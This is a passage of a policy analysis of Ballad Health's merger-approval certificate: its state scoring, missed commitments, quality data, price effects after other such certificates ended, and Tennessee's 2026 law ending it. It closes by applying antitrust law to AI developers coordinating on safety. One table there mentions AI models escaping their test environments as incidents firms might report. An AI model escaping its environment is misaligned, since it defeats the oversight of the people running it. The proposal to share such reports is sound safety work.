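The last two totals add up to more than $308 million because extra spending on rural and children's health doesn't reduce what Ballad owes on the other plans.

Ballad is furthest behind on its behavioral health spending. It has spent 53 percent of the commitment in 70 percent of the time, but its official shortfall is only about $4 million because in 2021 the states let it move required spending from earlier years to later ones. The revised schedule required $49 million by June 2025. Ballad now has to spend about $13.4 million a year to finish on time, slightly more than the $13.0 million that Virginia credited for fiscal 2025.

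Access to mental health care has also declined. The share of patients who received follow-up care within a week of a hospital stay for mental illness fell from 33 percent before the merger to 21 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Department Annual Report* (2025). The region is short of clinicians, so more spending might not have prevented the decline, but mental health care needed the promised investment.

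### Penalties

Tennessee can require corrective action, make Ballad carry a spending shortfall forward, seek a remedy for excessive prices, or end the certificate. In 2020 the department and Ballad exchanged letters about a remedy for a shortfall in fiscal 2019. In his report on fiscal 2025, Landsman called the behavioral health shortfall the "major area of non-compliance." He recommended no further remedy because Ballad had reduced the shortfall two years in a row.

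The two systems filed a plan for undoing their merger when they applied for the certificate in 2016. But after eight years of shared management and service closures, Ballad would be difficult to break up, which weakens the threat to end the certificate. FTC staff identified the same weakness in such threats generally.

### How Ballad earned 93.78 points

Tennessee gave Ballad an A in every year but two through fiscal 2023, according to a KFF Health News article republished by Medical Xpress (2024). The state suspended scoring in those two years because of the pandemic. Ballad scored 93.6 out of 100 for fiscal 2023 and 93.78 for fiscal 2024. The department considered a score of 85 or more satisfactory.

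The Tennessee Department of Health shows how it calculated the 2024 score:

| Part | Weight | Ballad's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | 50% | 100 | 50.00 |
| Access to care | 30% | 87.1 | 26.13 |
| Quality | 20% | 88.25 | 17.65 |
| Total | | | 93.78 |

Compliance with the price rules and related economic terms counted only as a separate pass or fail.

Ballad got all 50 points for population health, none of which depended on whether people became healthier. It earned them by spending the required $11 million and completing 15 steps that it had proposed in its plan and the department had accepted.

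In the quality part, Ballad could earn 15 of the 20 points just by sending data to the state on time. The other 5 depended on how many of 17 measures, such as infection rates, were better than before the merger. Ballad improved on 9 of them and earned 2.65 points.

The access part depended more on results, but about 6 of its 30 points were for conducting and reporting on patient surveys. In total, Ballad could have earned about 71 points without improving any measure of care. It would then have needed about 14 of the remaining 29 points to reach 85.

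The scoring also counted any improvement, however small. Ballad earned full credit for raising its substance abuse screening rate for admitted patients from zero to 0.01 percent. It performed four such screenings outside its emergency rooms that year. The department did not test whether differences from the baseline were statistically significant.

KFF Health News recalculated the 2023 score based on performance and got about 79.7, below the satisfactory level. Replacing the 15 reporting points for 2024 with credit for quality results gives about 86.7, so Ballad would still have passed that year, because more of its quality measures had improved and the population health points would not have changed.

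The state removed health outcomes from the population health score because the pandemic had harmed public health in ways Ballad couldn't control. Some of those outcomes, such as third-grade reading scores, have little to do with hospitals anyway. But the measures that replaced them tracked whether Ballad carried out its plans, not whether the plans worked. States could make the same mistake with an AI safety agreement if they gave developers most of their credit for filing test reports.

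### Results by year

| Fiscal year | Score | Quality measures better than before the merger | Charity care requirement | Main changes to hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | A, except in two unscored years | Most goals missed, by KFF Health News' count | Waived each year | One Greeneville hospital converted; Kingsport maternity units combined; Lee County hospital reopened |
| 2023 | 93.6 | Most goals missed, by the same count | Waived | Mountain View hospital in Norton closed |
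| 2024 | 93.78 | 9 of 17 | Waived | Surgery at Hawkins County hospital closed |
| 2025 | None | 10 of 17 | Met under a new definition | Flood destroyed Unicoi County hospital |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

KFF Health News reported in 2025 that Ballad had missed about three-fourths of the state's quality goals over four years. In fiscal 2024, Ballad missed 8 of the 17 scored measures, or 47 percent. Both figures can be right if earlier years were much worse, or if KFF also counted measures that Ballad only had to report.

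Some kinds of patient harm have become much rarer. Pressure ulcers fell from 1.07 per 1,000 discharges before the merger to 0.36 in fiscal 2024 and 0.18 in 2025. The rate of accidental punctures during treatment fell from 1.18 to 0.09 by 2024. But the infection rate rose from 0.71 to 3.37 after hysterectomies and from 2.13 to 3.70 after colon surgery. The rate of postoperative kidney injuries requiring dialysis doubled.

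The pandemic probably explains some of the decline, since quality fell at hospitals nationwide, but Landsman noted that most hospitals had since recovered. The Virginia Department of Health found that most of Ballad's measures in fiscal 2025 were similar to or better than a peer group's. Ballad's rates of urinary infections from catheters and of infections after the two kinds of surgery were still higher than the peer group's and the national rates.

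None of the 17 scored measures was a death rate, so Ballad could have earned all the points for quality results even if it had the higher mortality that Chun and colleagues found after COPA mergers.

In September 2024 inspectors found that patients at Johnson City Medical Center, one of Ballad's three main referral hospitals, were in "immediate jeopardy," the most serious kind of federal finding. A follow-up inspection cleared the hospital by mid-November. Ballad told Virginia's monitor about the finding and how it had responded, and Virginia found that Ballad had met the accreditation condition for the year.

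#### Emergency rooms

Ballad's emergency rooms look better on some measures than on others. The share of patients seen within an appropriate time rose from 40.7 percent before the merger to 50.5 percent in fiscal 2024. That year, the share who left without being seen also fell below its earlier level.

Patients admitted from the emergency room waited longer to leave it in the years after the merger. Their median wait after the decision to admit them rose to 236 minutes in 2023, then fell to 160 minutes in 2024. Patients' satisfaction score for access to emergency care fell from 84 before the merger to 68 in fiscal 2023, then rose to 73 in fiscal 2024.

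#### Charity care

The states changed the definition of charity care between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Ballad reported $106.6 million in charity care for fiscal 2024 but needed a waiver of the requirement. For fiscal 2025, under the new definition, it reported $65.8 million and exceeded the requirement by 45 percent.

The old definition included the costs of treating Medicaid patients that Medicaid did not pay. Virginia and Tennessee had since expanded coverage and raised payments, so these unpaid costs shrank and Ballad could not reach the target. The new definition leaves them out. The change is reasonable because a hospital shouldn't fail a charity requirement when a public program starts paying more. Virginia also calculated that Ballad would have met the new requirement in 2023 and 2024.

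### Suspensions, waivers and amendments

On March 25, 2020, Ballad notified Tennessee that the pandemic was an emergency under the terms, and the state suspended some of Ballad's obligations. On December 3, 2021, more than 20 months later, the state wrote to Ballad about resuming them. Suspending rules in an emergency is sensible, but this suspension left a long gap in supervision soon after the merger.

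Many of the waivers concern physicians. Ballad may not employ more than 35 percent of the doctors in a specialty in its urban counties without permission, a rule meant to preserve independent practices that can compete with it. The state has granted exceptions for specialties including neurosurgery, neurology and heart surgery. A small region may have only a few doctors in some of these specialties, so hiring one can break the limit. Each exception may be justified, but together they weaken the rule.

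Tennessee also approved closures and consolidations of services, extended Ballad's first three-year spending plans by a year, and gave it more time to submit a plan for buildings and equipment. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the state let Ballad delay some reports.

Tennessee has restated the terms of certification five times:

| Version | Date | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | July 2019 | General revision |
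| Second | April 2021 | General revision; the state replaced the spending schedule that December |
| Third | July 2022 | General revision |
| Fourth | July 2023 | Population health scored on spending and completed steps |
| Fifth | January 2025 | New scoring system, charity care terms and rural hospital commitments |

Ballad has also regained the right to oppose competitors' applications for certificates of need, the state permits for new health facilities. A competitor that needs a permit may now have to overcome Ballad's objections, although the COPA itself, as the Tennessee health department says, does not keep new competitors out of the region. The FTC's settlement with Phoebe Putney, by contrast, temporarily barred such objections.

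### The new scoring system

Tennessee announced the fifth version in May 2025, after more than a year of negotiations with Ballad. The Tennessee Department of Health (2025) said it had raised the weight of quality from 20 to 40 percent, while KFF Health News reported an increase from 5 to 32 percent. Both figures are correct because the state counted the entire quality part of the score, while KFF Health News counted only the points that depend on results. Those points made up a quarter of the 20 percent under the old terms and make up 32 of the 40 points under the new ones. The other 8 points presumably reward reporting.

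The passing scores fell at the same time:

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality part of the score | 20% | 40% |
| Quality points that depend on results | 5 | 32 |
| Score showing a "clear and convincing" benefit | 85 | 70 |
| Score required to pass | Not comparable | 60 |

The state may also raise or lower the total by up to 5 points based on "reputable information" outside the scoring rules. A score of 65 could therefore count as a clear and convincing benefit. KFF Health News pointed out that Ballad could score 55 without risking a breakup.

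KFF Health News called this a lower standard, but the new passing score of 70 may require better results than the old one of 85. Ballad could earn about 71 points under the old system without improving care, while the new system gives up to 20 points for supplying data. How much better the results must be depends on how many points Ballad can still earn by spending money and completing its own plans.

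It also depends on the new baselines, the levels that Ballad has to beat. The state had not published them when KFF Health News reported on the change, and a department spokesman said it would not do so until 2027. The state gave no score for fiscal 2025 because the rules changed halfway through the year. In August 2026, its web page listed no report for fiscal 2026. The last two annual reports came out in April, so the first score under the new system will probably appear in spring 2027.

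The public has received some information in the meantime. Landsman compared the 2025 results with the old baselines, Virginia published its own count, and Ballad Health posts a quality scorecard on its website. These sources show whether care has improved since the merger, but not whether the new targets are easier than the old ones.

The delay matters because the ten-year agreement ends in 2028. Dani Cook, who has organized protests against Ballad for years, asked why the state would bother to reveal the new measures in the last year. On the usual schedule, Tennessee would publish one score in 2027 and another in 2028, leaving little time to act on a bad result.

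### Ballad's defense

Ballad's strongest argument is that it has kept rural hospitals open. Ballad Health (2022) pointed out that one hospital in the region had closed before the merger and that others had financial problems. Ballad reopened the hospital in Lee County, Virginia, in 2021. The share of people living within 15 miles of an acute care hospital has risen from 97.3 to 98.1 percent.

The state data mostly support this claim. Ballad closed Mountain View in Norton as part of a consolidation and turned one of the Greeneville hospitals into an addiction treatment center for pregnant women and mothers. Other hospitals stayed open with fewer services. Hawkins County lost its surgery unit, and Sycamore Shoals Hospital's intensive care moved to Johnson City. The Unicoi County hospital closed because Hurricane Helene's floodwaters destroyed it, and Ballad plans to rebuild it.

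Nobody knows how many of these hospitals would have survived without the merger. Tennessee's new terms extend the rural commitments to 2028, but only if the federal government approved a Medicaid payment program by the end of 2025. Otherwise, the commitments end in the agreement's eighth year. Rural access therefore still depends on public money as well as on the merger.

Ballad also reported $45.2 million in efficiency savings for fiscal 2025 and more than $50 million the year before. The states' audits confirm that Ballad put tens of millions of dollars into the required plans, but they do not show that the merger was needed for the savings, some of which the two systems might have achieved separately.

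For several years Ballad spent too little on buildings and equipment. Between 2019 and 2024 its investment averaged 77 percent of depreciation, the accounting estimate of how much value its property loses each year. Large rural systems averaged 103 percent between 2019 and 2023. A price cap can encourage hospitals to delay investment, though the pandemic also led many of them to save cash. In fiscal 2025 Ballad raised its investment to 128 percent of depreciation.

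Ballad's staffing has improved. Annual nurse turnover fell to 12.6 percent in fiscal 2025, the lowest since the merger. Ballad Health (2025) attributed the drop to three large wage increases since 2019 and new childcare centers, and reported that turnover was below 12 percent by December 2025. The Tennessee health department also reports more nursing hours per patient.

The public health record is less impressive beside that of similar counties. The share of mothers who smoked during pregnancy fell from about 25 percent in 2014 to 8.9 percent in 2024 in Ballad's Tennessee counties. It fell by almost the same proportion in similar counties, from 22.6 to 8.0 percent. Much of the decline came before the merger could have had any effect.

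Tennessee made a similar comparison for babies born with drug withdrawal. It said that Ballad's counties had improved faster than similar ones, with the rate falling from 49.7 to 34.0 per 1,000 births in Ballad's counties and from 26.2 to 16.8 in the others. The drop in Ballad's counties was larger in absolute terms but smaller in proportion, at 32 percent compared with 36 percent.

The drop in preventable hospital stays among people aged 65 and over is better evidence for Ballad. The rate fell from 72 per 1,000 in 2017 to 57 in 2019, before the pandemic kept people away from hospitals, and was still only 42 in 2024. The state's report does not compare this with other counties, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to Ballad.

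### The critics' case

Angie Odom, a commissioner in Carter County, Tennessee, told KFF Health News that she took her 12-year-old daughter over 100 miles to Knoxville for surgery rather than use Ballad. She said of the new scoring system, "They've made a way that they can fail and still pass." Ballad's spokeswoman responded that quality had steadily improved in recent years and repeated the company's complaints about the outlet's coverage. KFF Health News said it had reviewed the complaints and found nothing to correct.

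State data support both sides on quality. Ballad improved on 13 of 18 measures between fiscal 2024 and 2025, but 7 were still worse than before the merger. Patients' opinions have recovered less. In the standard national survey, the share who would recommend their hospital fell from 73.7 percent in 2017 to 60.5 percent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Ratings of how well nurses and doctors communicate have risen since 2021 but are also below their earlier levels.

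Landsman's survey seems much more favorable. He sent it to about 300 patients after nobody attended his listening sessions, and 36 of the 40 who answered the question would recommend Ballad. The two surveys may not conflict, because the 60.5 percent figure probably includes only patients who would "definitely" recommend the hospital. When the state also counted those who "probably" would, it got about 90 percent in fiscal 2024, the same as Landsman. Patients may have become less enthusiastic without rejecting Ballad. Landsman's sample was small, though, and neither survey includes people like Odom's daughter who went elsewhere.

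The critics are right that an A grade said little about the quality of care. They have less evidence that the merger caused the decline, because the states mostly compare Ballad with its own past and the pandemic began two years after the merger. For the same reason, it is hard for the states to credit the merger with improvements. In April 2026 Tennessee again found that Ballad provided a public advantage, but it noted uneven quality, the behavioral health shortfall and the need for more investment. In May Virginia again found that the benefits outweighed the harm. But a Tennessee bill from the same year would end that state's oversight in 2028.

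## What happens when supervision ends

A COPA can end when the legislature repeals it, a legal time limit runs out, or the state or the hospital withdraws. The hospitals stay merged in each case. Economists have studied prices after three certificates ended and found increases each time. Tennessee decided in 2026 to end Ballad Health's certificate in 2028, with some protections that the earlier exits lacked.

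### Why competition does not return

Two hospitals that have spent years under one owner are hard to separate because they have usually combined departments, moved staff and signed joint contracts with insurers. In a letter to a Tennessee legislator, the FTC (2026) quoted its staff's January 2017 warning, given before the Ballad merger, about "the challenges of prying apart an integrated system of 19 hospitals." Ballad has since combined the maternity units in Kingsport and closed or moved other services, so two independent systems would have to rebuild some of what they once had. AI developers that had only signed an agreement could go back to competing much more easily.

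Federal enforcers could in theory sue to break up the merged hospital system after its certificate ends. Delay alone would not prevent the suit, since in *United States v. du Pont* (1957) the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a purchase of General Motors stock about 30 years after it took place. But selling stock is much simpler than dividing a hospital system, and a court might also have to decide whether a merger that was exempt when it closed can become illegal later. Even if the enforcers won, the hospitals may stay merged. The FTC won its Supreme Court case against Phoebe Putney in 2013, but the 2015 settlement left both hospitals in Albany, Georgia, under one owner.

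The FTC can't sue over high prices alone either. Under American antitrust law, a firm that obtained its monopoly lawfully may charge any price, as long as it doesn't keep rivals out illegally.

A new competitor would help, but general hospitals are slow and expensive to build, and many states first require a certificate of need (CON). North Carolina, where the Asheville merger took place, still has a CON law. Judges there rejected arguments against it in December 2025, according to *A CON-tinuous Fight* (2026) in the Wake Forest Law Review.

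Even a successful new hospital restores only part of the lost competition. In the earlier 60–40 example, the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 5,200 to 10,000. If a new hospital then wins 20 percent of patients, the index falls to 80² + 20² = 6,800. Insurers also gain little leverage until the new hospital is large enough that they can sell a plan without the old one.

### How three certificates ended

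Mission Health lobbied North Carolina's legislature, which repealed the COPA law in 2015. The repeal ended the state's oversight in September 2016, but it did not separate Asheville's hospitals, which had merged in 1998. Carolina Journal's *Scrapping the certificate of public advantage*, an opinion piece, criticized the lack of openness in the final hours of the session, when legislators passed the repeal. It also quoted the John Locke Foundation, a free-market group that regarded COPAs as a way around antitrust law. To people with that view, repeal could still look like a reform in favor of competition.

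Kip Sturgis, the state attorney who had overseen Mission's certificate, does not recommend COPAs, partly because hospitals can eventually escape the supervision.

Benefis Health persuaded Montana's legislature to pass a bill in 2007 that effectively ended its certificate. The state's attorney general, whose department had approved the merger, objected, but the bill took effect in 2009. Mark Callister, who had overseen the certificate for the state, later warned that the "end game or exit strategy" could leave a community with concentrated and unregulated market power.

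An adviser to Montana's insurance commissioner gave an example of that power. The state employees' health plan had tried to cut costs through reference pricing, which ties its payments to each hospital to a common benchmark. According to the adviser, Benefis was able to hold out longer than any other hospital. The 2022 FTC staff paper includes this account. It also reports that Benefis's chief executive said he had not observed the price increases that economists found after the certificate ended.

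MaineHealth's certificate expired in May 2015 because Maine's law limited it to six years. Maine repealed the law itself eight years later, and the FTC congratulated the state, according to National Law Review's *FTC Says State Oversight Cannot Effectively Displace Competition Among Health Care Providers* (2023). The repeal did not release MaineHealth from anything, since its certificate had already expired. The effect of repealing a COPA law therefore depends on whether a hospital is still under supervision.

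### Prices and quality after the certificates ended

Garmon and Bhatt, whose article also covers the period of supervision, found large and statistically significant price increases after these three certificates ended. The table gives their results relative to similar hospitals, as FTC staff reported them. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Hospital | Price increase while the certificate was in force | Price increase afterward | Further rise if both figures start from before the merger |
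|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 25% on average | 38% or more | About 10% or more |
| Benefis | About zero | 20% or more | 20% or more |
| Southern Maine Medical Center | 8–13%, not significant | Almost 50% | About 33–39% |
| Maine Medical Center, which had no cap | 38% | 62% | About 17% |

FTC staff write that Mission's prices rose "another 38%" after supervision ended. The figure is ambiguous, but "another" suggests an increase on top of the earlier 25 percent. In that case, prices would have ended about 73 percent above those of similar hospitals (1.25 × 1.38 = 1.73).

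The Maine figures suggest a different reading of Mission's. For Maine Medical Center, FTC staff give price increases of 38 percent for the period under the certificate and 62 percent for the period after it, with an average of 50 percent for the whole time since the merger. That average makes sense only if both increases are measured from prices before the merger. Prices would then have risen by about 17 percent when the certificate ended (1.62/1.38 = 1.17). If Mission's figures work the same way, its prices rose by a further 10 percent or so, rather than 38 percent.

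Mission is therefore weaker evidence about the end of supervision than the 38 percent figure suggests. Its largest earlier increases also came several years into the certificate, so by 2015 its prices may already have been more than 25 percent above those of similar hospitals. Some of the later rise may have continued a trend the state had failed to stop. The timing is also unclear, because the legislature repealed the law in 2015 but the certificate lasted until September 2016. Between those dates, Mission had less reason to worry about the state because it knew supervision would soon end.

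Benefis is the clearest case because the increase is the same under both readings. The same hospital served the same town under the same owner before and after the change. The study's data run to 2013, about four years after the law took effect.

At Southern Maine Medical Center, the price increase after the certificate expired was larger, but losing the margin cap may not explain all of it. Prices at Maine Medical Center also rose further after 2015, although the state had never capped them. MaineHealth may have gained leverage by negotiating for two uncapped hospitals instead of one, or something else, such as its other acquisitions, may have raised prices at both. In that case, the same cause could account for up to half of the rise at Southern Maine.

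Quality at Southern Maine declined on most measures after the certificate expired. It was the only one of the mergers with quality data, so nobody can tell whether quality also declined at Mission or Benefis. A decline after a price cap ends doesn't fit the earlier model of price and quality, in which a hospital that can raise its prices has more to gain from attracting patients. Maine's certificate had required the hospital to maintain quality, and losing that requirement may have mattered more than the freedom to raise prices.

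### HCA's purchase of Mission

HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, bought Mission in February 2019 for $1.5 billion. North Carolina had approved the original merger partly to keep an out-of-state, for-profit company from buying Mission. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *The Harms of Hospital Mergers and How to Stop Them* (2023), the deal included improvements to facilities, expanded charity care and protections for rural communities. Mission's chief executive called it "a tremendous win" for the region.

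In *To Oversee or Not to Oversee*, a brief for the Milbank Memorial Fund, Fuse Brown (2019) argued that the repeal had turned Mission into an unregulated monopoly, which then offered itself for sale. She warned other states that hospitals might use COPAs as a long-term strategy for obtaining such a monopoly, accepting supervision to get past federal enforcers and lobbying later to remove it. KFF Health News also found that ending a COPA can make a hospital more attractive to buyers, according to Manchester Times' *Trump FTC warns TN against repealing Ballad hospital monopoly*. A buyer will presumably pay more for a monopoly that comes without limits on prices and profits.

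The price increase measured after the repeal came before HCA took over, so for-profit ownership did not cause it. The prospect of a sale could have contributed, since higher revenue makes a hospital worth more, but the price study can't separate that effect from the effect of losing supervision.

The evidence on patient safety is harder to interpret. In February 2024 federal regulators found that patients at Mission Hospital were in "immediate jeopardy," five years after HCA bought the hospital and more than seven years after the certificate ended. The sale, the end of the certificate and the pandemic could all have contributed. Ballad's largest hospital in Johnson City received the same finding seven months later, while it was a nonprofit supervised by two states. The finding at Mission alone therefore does not show that either HCA or the end of the certificate made care less safe.

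### The end of the Huntington certificate

It is unclear whether West Virginia has stopped supervising the merged hospitals in Huntington. In 2022 FTC staff wrote that Cabell Huntington Hospital's certificate would end in 2024, but another source gives 2025. The owner's seven-year duty to keep St. Mary's open would have run until May 2025 if it began with the merger, which may explain why the dates differ.

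There is also no published study of the merger's effects on prices after the certificate was due to end. The FTC planned to cover Huntington and Ballad in the same study but has not finished it.

### Tennessee's decision to end Ballad's certificate

Tennessee's legislature voted in April 2026 to end Ballad's certificate, the same month the state's health department again found that Ballad provided a public advantage. Legislators had introduced Senate Bill 2414 and its companion, House Bill 2278, in February as placeholders that only required a yearly report on public health benefits and grants. A Senate amendment later replaced the entire text.

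The Senate passed the new version 33–0 on March 26. The House amended the bill and passed it 79–14 on April 6, and the Senate accepted the change 29–1 on April 16, according to PRIA's *SB 2414*, a legislative tracking page. The bill is now law as Public Chapter 904, according to LegiList's *SB 2414*. It is unclear whether Governor Bill Lee signed it, but a Tennessee bill can become law without the governor's signature if he doesn't veto it.

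The final text in Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026) contains these rules:

- Any certificate in effect on June 30, 2028, expires automatically.
- The price limits in effect on that date continue until June 30, 2033, or until a new inpatient acute care hospital opens in the certificate's service area, whichever comes first.
- The attorney general supervises the price limits under an agreement with the hospital system, which pays the cost. The limits can change only if both agree in writing.
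- An acute care hospital in the area no longer needs a CON.
- The attorney general keeps the power to enforce state and federal antitrust law.

The act does not repeal Tennessee's COPA law, so other hospitals could apparently still apply for a certificate.

Price limits are the only conditions that will remain. Tennessee will stop supervising Ballad's quality, access to care, public health programs, research and education spending, investment in buildings, and employee protections. From 2028 to 2033, Ballad could therefore operate with capped prices, no major local competitor for inpatients, and no state quality requirements under the certificate. In the model of price and quality, a hospital has the weakest financial reason to improve care under these circumstances. Medicare's quality programs and hospital inspections will continue, but they also apply to hospitals that have competitors.

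The expiration date falls at the end of Ballad's ten-year spending plans, but the act contains no rule for money Ballad still owes then.

The price limits could also change before 2028. Tennessee has already restated Ballad's terms five times. The act extends whatever limits are in effect on the expiration date, so if the state loosens them before then, the looser limits will continue. After that date, the attorney general can't tighten the limits without Ballad's consent.

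#### The clause about a new hospital

Price limits end early if a new inpatient acute care hospital opens, because legislators expected it to provide competition. But the act sets no minimum size for the new hospital, so a small one near the edge of the region could release Ballad from price limits even in distant towns where patients would still have no alternative.

The act also does not require a competitor to own the new hospital. If Ballad's replacement for the flooded Unicoi County hospital opened after June 2028, Ballad might argue that it counted as new. The attorney general could reply that a replacement is not new, or that legislators clearly meant a competitor's hospital. A sentence in the act defining "new hospital" could have prevented such a dispute.

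#### The sponsors' reasons and Ballad's position

Lawmakers said that ending Ballad Health's certificate in northeastern Tennessee would strengthen accountability and help restore health care competition, according to Electric 94.9's *Subcommittee approves bill to terminate Ballad Health COPA agreement*. SuperTalk 92.9's *Bill advances in TN that could remove Ballad Health COPA* notes that it would also free Ballad from requirements in more than 100 pages of terms.

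The argument about accountability is hard to follow because the act removes most of what the state can hold Ballad accountable for. It makes more sense as a judgment that the health department's supervision had not worked and that the attorney general would be stricter about prices. The argument about competition depends almost entirely on whether someone builds a competing hospital.

Ballad did not publicly take a side. Its spokeswoman, Hillary Edwards, told reporters that Ballad was deferring to lawmakers on future policy. Mission and Benefis had openly sought the end of their certificates, but there is no evidence that Ballad did the same.

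### The FTC's letter

Representative David Hawk, a Republican from Greeneville, asked the FTC about the bills on March 27. Three FTC directors answered on April 1, after the Senate had passed its version and before the House amended it.

The directors repeated the FTC's general advice against COPA laws but added a caveat. If a state ends a certificate where no competing hospital system exists, the monopoly escapes state regulation after having already escaped federal antitrust review. They wrote that this is in many ways "the worst possible outcome for patients."

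In 2026 the FTC was thus defending supervision that its staff had opposed in 2016 and 2017. The positions are consistent, because the staff preferred competition to a supervised monopoly but preferred a supervised monopoly to an unsupervised one. They did not say how long Tennessee should continue supervising Ballad, although their earlier work implied that it might have to do so forever.

The FTC directors were also worried about a two-year gap. Under the Senate's version, Ballad's certificate would end in June 2028, while a separate bill would keep the CON requirement for acute care hospitals until July 2030. Ballad had regained its right to oppose competitors' CON applications and could use it during those two years to keep competitors out. The directors advised legislators to remove the CON requirement no later than the day the certificate expired.

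The House did this for Ballad's region five days later. Representative Timothy Hill, who sponsored the amendment, said it would encourage competition, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Ballad Health COPA moves closer to being dissolved*. It is not clear whether he was responding to the letter. The directors' other concern, the loss of oversight for quality and access, remained.

### The separate law on new hospitals

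Senate Bill 1369 and House Bill 819 phase out more of Tennessee's CON program across the whole state. The governor signed the bill on May 5, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1369*, and it became Public Chapter 887. Together with the local exemption in Ballad's region, it produces this schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2028 | Ballad's certificate expires; acute care hospitals in its area need no CON |
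| July 1, 2028 | No CON for cardiac catheterization or freestanding emergency departments anywhere in Tennessee |
| July 1, 2030 | No CON for acute care hospitals anywhere in Tennessee |
| June 30, 2033 | Ballad's remaining price limits end, if they have not ended earlier |

The Manchester Times' *Tennessee legislature continues it's piece by piece unwinding* gives July 2028 as the date for acute care hospitals statewide. The Tennessee Hospital Association (2026) and the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *2026 Legislative Recap* (2026) give July 2030, which is also one of the effective dates in the bill's history.

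The federal government had pressed for the change. CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* reports that the Trump administration tied part of its rural health funding to commitments such as ending CON laws. Tennessee received about $207 million for the program's first year. HCA, which now owns Mission, had lobbied for full repeal of Tennessee's CON law in 2024.

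The Tennessee Hospital Association opposed faster changes, arguing that they could destabilize rural hospitals. A newcomer could take the profitable heart surgery and hip replacement patients, whose payments help nonprofit hospitals cover emergency care that loses money. Legislators partly addressed this by requiring hospitals newly licensed under the 2030 rules to accept TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, and provide a comparable amount of charity care.

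The local exemption for Ballad's region contains no such requirement, so a hospital that opened there between 2028 and 2030 might avoid the duties that later newcomers would have. This may not matter, because a general hospital takes years to plan and build. The low patient numbers and payment rates that led the states to approve the merger may also discourage competitors. If one comes anyway, it could weaken the rural hospitals that the merger was supposed to protect.

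### What Virginia may do

Virginia has not decided when to end its own agreement with Ballad. House Bill 300 would end it on June 30, 2028, and keep price limits for another five years. The House passed the bill 81–15 in February 2026, but a Senate committee voted 15–0 to carry it over to 2027 (PRIA, *Expiration of cooperative agreements*).

Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 300* (2026), a Senate committee draft, differs from Tennessee's act in several ways. The health commissioner would supervise the price limits, with annual reports to the attorney general. The limits would last the full five years even if a new hospital opened. Ballad would face a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each violation, though the draft does not specify whether a year of excessive prices counts as one violation or many. The state could charge Ballad for supervision, normally up to $200,000 a year.

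Under the draft, the same price limits would also apply to a buyer if Ballad sold substantially all of its main assets in Virginia without restoring competition for inpatient care. North Carolina had no such rule when HCA bought Mission.

Unless Virginia passes a bill, its agreement will apparently continue after Tennessee's certificate ends. Virginia would then have to supervise its part of the system largely alone. It would also have to decide which price limits apply after 2028, because its price conditions follow Tennessee's terms.

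If the Senate draft passed and a new hospital opened in Tennessee in 2030, Ballad's price limits would end there but continue in Virginia until 2033. Ballad could then accept lower prices in Virginia and demand higher ones in Tennessee, much as MaineHealth may have done with its capped and uncapped hospitals.

### Rules for ending a certificate

States have written several rules that could make an exit safer, but there is little evidence on how they work:

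| Rule | Where it exists | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Price limits outlast the certificate | Tennessee, up to five years; Indiana, even after revocation | None |
| New hospitals need no CON | Tennessee, in Ballad's area | Begins in 2028 |
| A buyer inherits the price limits | Virginia's Senate draft | Not law |
| The merged hospital may not oppose competitors' permits | Phoebe Putney's settlement, for up to five years; Ballad's original terms | Tennessee removed Ballad's ban |
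| The owner keeps one hospital separate | West Virginia, for at least seven years | No known attempt to separate the hospitals |
| The hospitals file a plan for undoing the merger | Ballad, in 2016 | Never used |

Continuing price limits are probably the most useful of these rules, since the evidence of harm after an exit is mostly about prices. They work less well over time. Tennessee's limits last five years, and someone must still check that Ballad complies. If no competitor has arrived by 2033, Ballad will be in the position Benefis reached in 2009.

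A state could instead make the end of supervision depend on competition, for example by keeping the price limits until independent hospitals treated at least 20 percent of local inpatients. It could apply the test separately to each part of a large region, so that a new hospital in one city would not end the limits everywhere. No state seems to have tried this. Tennessee's clause about a new hospital is the closest, but it depends only on the hospital opening, which may not give insurers and patients a real choice.

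Such a rule could require a state to supervise a hospital indefinitely if the town is too small to support two. That may be a consequence of allowing the merger, and legislators could take it into account before they approve one.

Plans to separate merged hospitals would be more credible if the state also kept separation practical. A hospital that keeps its own building, license, accounts and full set of services is easier to sell than one whose maternity ward and surgeons have moved across town. But keeping the hospitals this separate prevents much of the consolidation they give as a reason for merging.

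A later legislature can repeal any of these rules, just as the legislatures of North Carolina and Montana ended their states' supervision. A state could reduce that risk by putting the price limits in a contract with the hospital that remains enforceable after the statute is repealed. The agreement that Tennessee's attorney general must make with Ballad could serve this purpose if it directly binds Ballad and any later buyer.

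## Proposals for AI developers to coordinate on safety

AI developers can coordinate on safety without merging, but they must still comply with federal antitrust law. Their legal risk depends mostly on what they agree to do. Sharing accident reports carries little risk, while a court could treat an agreement to delay new models as a cartel.

### From incident reports to a joint delay

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell access to competing AI models. A plans to release a better model in March, and B plans to release one in May. They could make any of these agreements:

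| Agreement | What A and B promise | What each still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | To tell each other when a model escapes from its test environment, and how | Everything about its own products |
| Common tests | To run the same test of whether a model can break into computer systems | What to do about the result |
| Common release threshold | To hold back any model that does too well on that test until its safeguards pass a check | When to release a model that passes |
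| Joint delay | To release nothing new before January | Prices and features, but not timing |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects in the particular case. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that the choice between these standards would decide most cases about a joint slowdown in AI development, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers illegal per se.

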